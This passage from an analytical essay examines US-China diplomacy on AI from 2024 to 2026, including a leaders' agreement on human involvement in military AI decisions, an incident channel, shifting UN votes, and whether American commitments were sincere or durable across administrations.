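The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

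If Bessent was right, the leaders agreed on much more than Biden and Xi had in Lima two years earlier, when they spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima commitment in their published accounts, so each can quote the other. After Shenzhen, China could say that it had endorsed human control of AI in general, and the United States could say that the military commitment was less strict than Bessent's summary suggested. Being "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a whole campaign in advance.

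None of these steps committed either government to restraint in building AI. An incident channel helps them limit the damage when something goes wrong, so even a government that planned to compete as hard as possible would want one. The talks are still a better place to negotiate reciprocal limits than the General Assembly was in 2024, because officials can discuss particular systems without having to draft language that Cuba, Kenya and the European Union will all accept.

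### Bilateral contact and agreement at the UN

The two governments' contacts on AI increased between early 2025 and late 2026, while their agreement at the UN declined. But American and Chinese officials had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024, between the two resolutions, and the Lima statement followed that November. The 2026 meetings therefore partly restored a kind of contact that had existed under Biden, and the incident channel appears to be the main addition.

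The decline in mutual support at the UN came almost entirely from the American side, while China kept voting with most member states. It is unclear whether China would still co-sponsor an American resolution on civilian AI, because the United States doesn't seem to have offered one since March 2024.

There's no evidence that the administration opened the bilateral dialogue as a substitute for the UN. A simpler explanation is that it disliked large international bodies and preferred direct deals between leaders, on both AI and trade. Lovelace's warning about authoritarian influence is consistent with this explanation. A government that distrusts a rival can refuse to share an institution with it and still want a way to contact it, perhaps because of that distrust.

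The sequence shows that UN votes can be a poor guide to what happens between the two capitals. American refusals at the UN from September 2025 to February 2026 suggested that there would be very little cooperation with China on AI, yet the United States announced the dialogue within seven months of the vote on the panel. Its co-sponsorship of China's resolution in July 2024 had also not led to any visible restraint.

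### From one administration to the next

The American record after January 2025 suggests that one administration's endorsement is a poor predictor of the next one's position. The Trump administration voted against appointing a panel whose founding resolution cites both 2024 resolutions that the Biden administration had backed, although the content of the UN's work had changed much less than the US government had.

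Britain and Germany also changed their governing parties after the July resolution, Britain within days, and neither voted against the panel or abstained. A change of government is evidently not enough to end such support. It mattered in the United States because the two parties' leaders disagreed about the UN, about how dangerous AI was and about whether international rules would slow American companies. An observer in July 2024 could have known most of this and relied less on American support, given the chance that Trump would win in November.

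The new US administration let the August 2025 resolution pass, then denounced it within a month. American diplomats in New York may not yet have had instructions from the White House, or may have considered the text too weak to be worth opposing. Either way, the administration's silence did not predict its conduct weeks later, and positions at the UN can be short-lived even without a change of president.

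China's leadership stayed the same and its position barely changed. Throughout, it supported the panel, asked for more capacity-building and favoured a central role for the UN. That makes a Chinese endorsement look more durable than an American one, at least while Xi remains in power. But these votes required nothing difficult of China and pleased the developing countries whose support it wanted, so its consistency may only reflect a policy that suited it.

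### Whether the reversal shows insincerity

Defenders of the 2024 exchange can reasonably object that what Trump's officials did in 2025 shows nothing about what Biden's officials meant in 2024, since they were different people with different views. Those who negotiated the March resolution had good reason to believe in it, and they went on to support the compact and take AI to the Security Council, at a meeting Blinken chaired a month before he left office. If they had been feigning interest in the UN to win over developing countries, they would have had less reason to continue after losing the election, when they could expect little reward.

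There is good reason to think US officials were sincere about working through the UN, but not that they meant to hold back in competing with China. The same officials were tightening controls on chips and investment and encouraging American companies to stay ahead. They could sincerely have wanted both shared principles and a permanent lead over China.

The sincerity of American officials would also have been of limited use to a Chinese official deciding whether to hold back on some AI capability. The United States co-sponsored China's July resolution less than seven months before the change of president. Restraint in AI might mean giving up an advantage for years, and China would have needed some confidence that American restraint would last as long. Congress could have provided some by writing a commitment into law, as it did for human control of nuclear weapons, or the two governments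 could have agreed on a treaty. Co-sponsoring a General Assembly resolution did not legally bind the next president.
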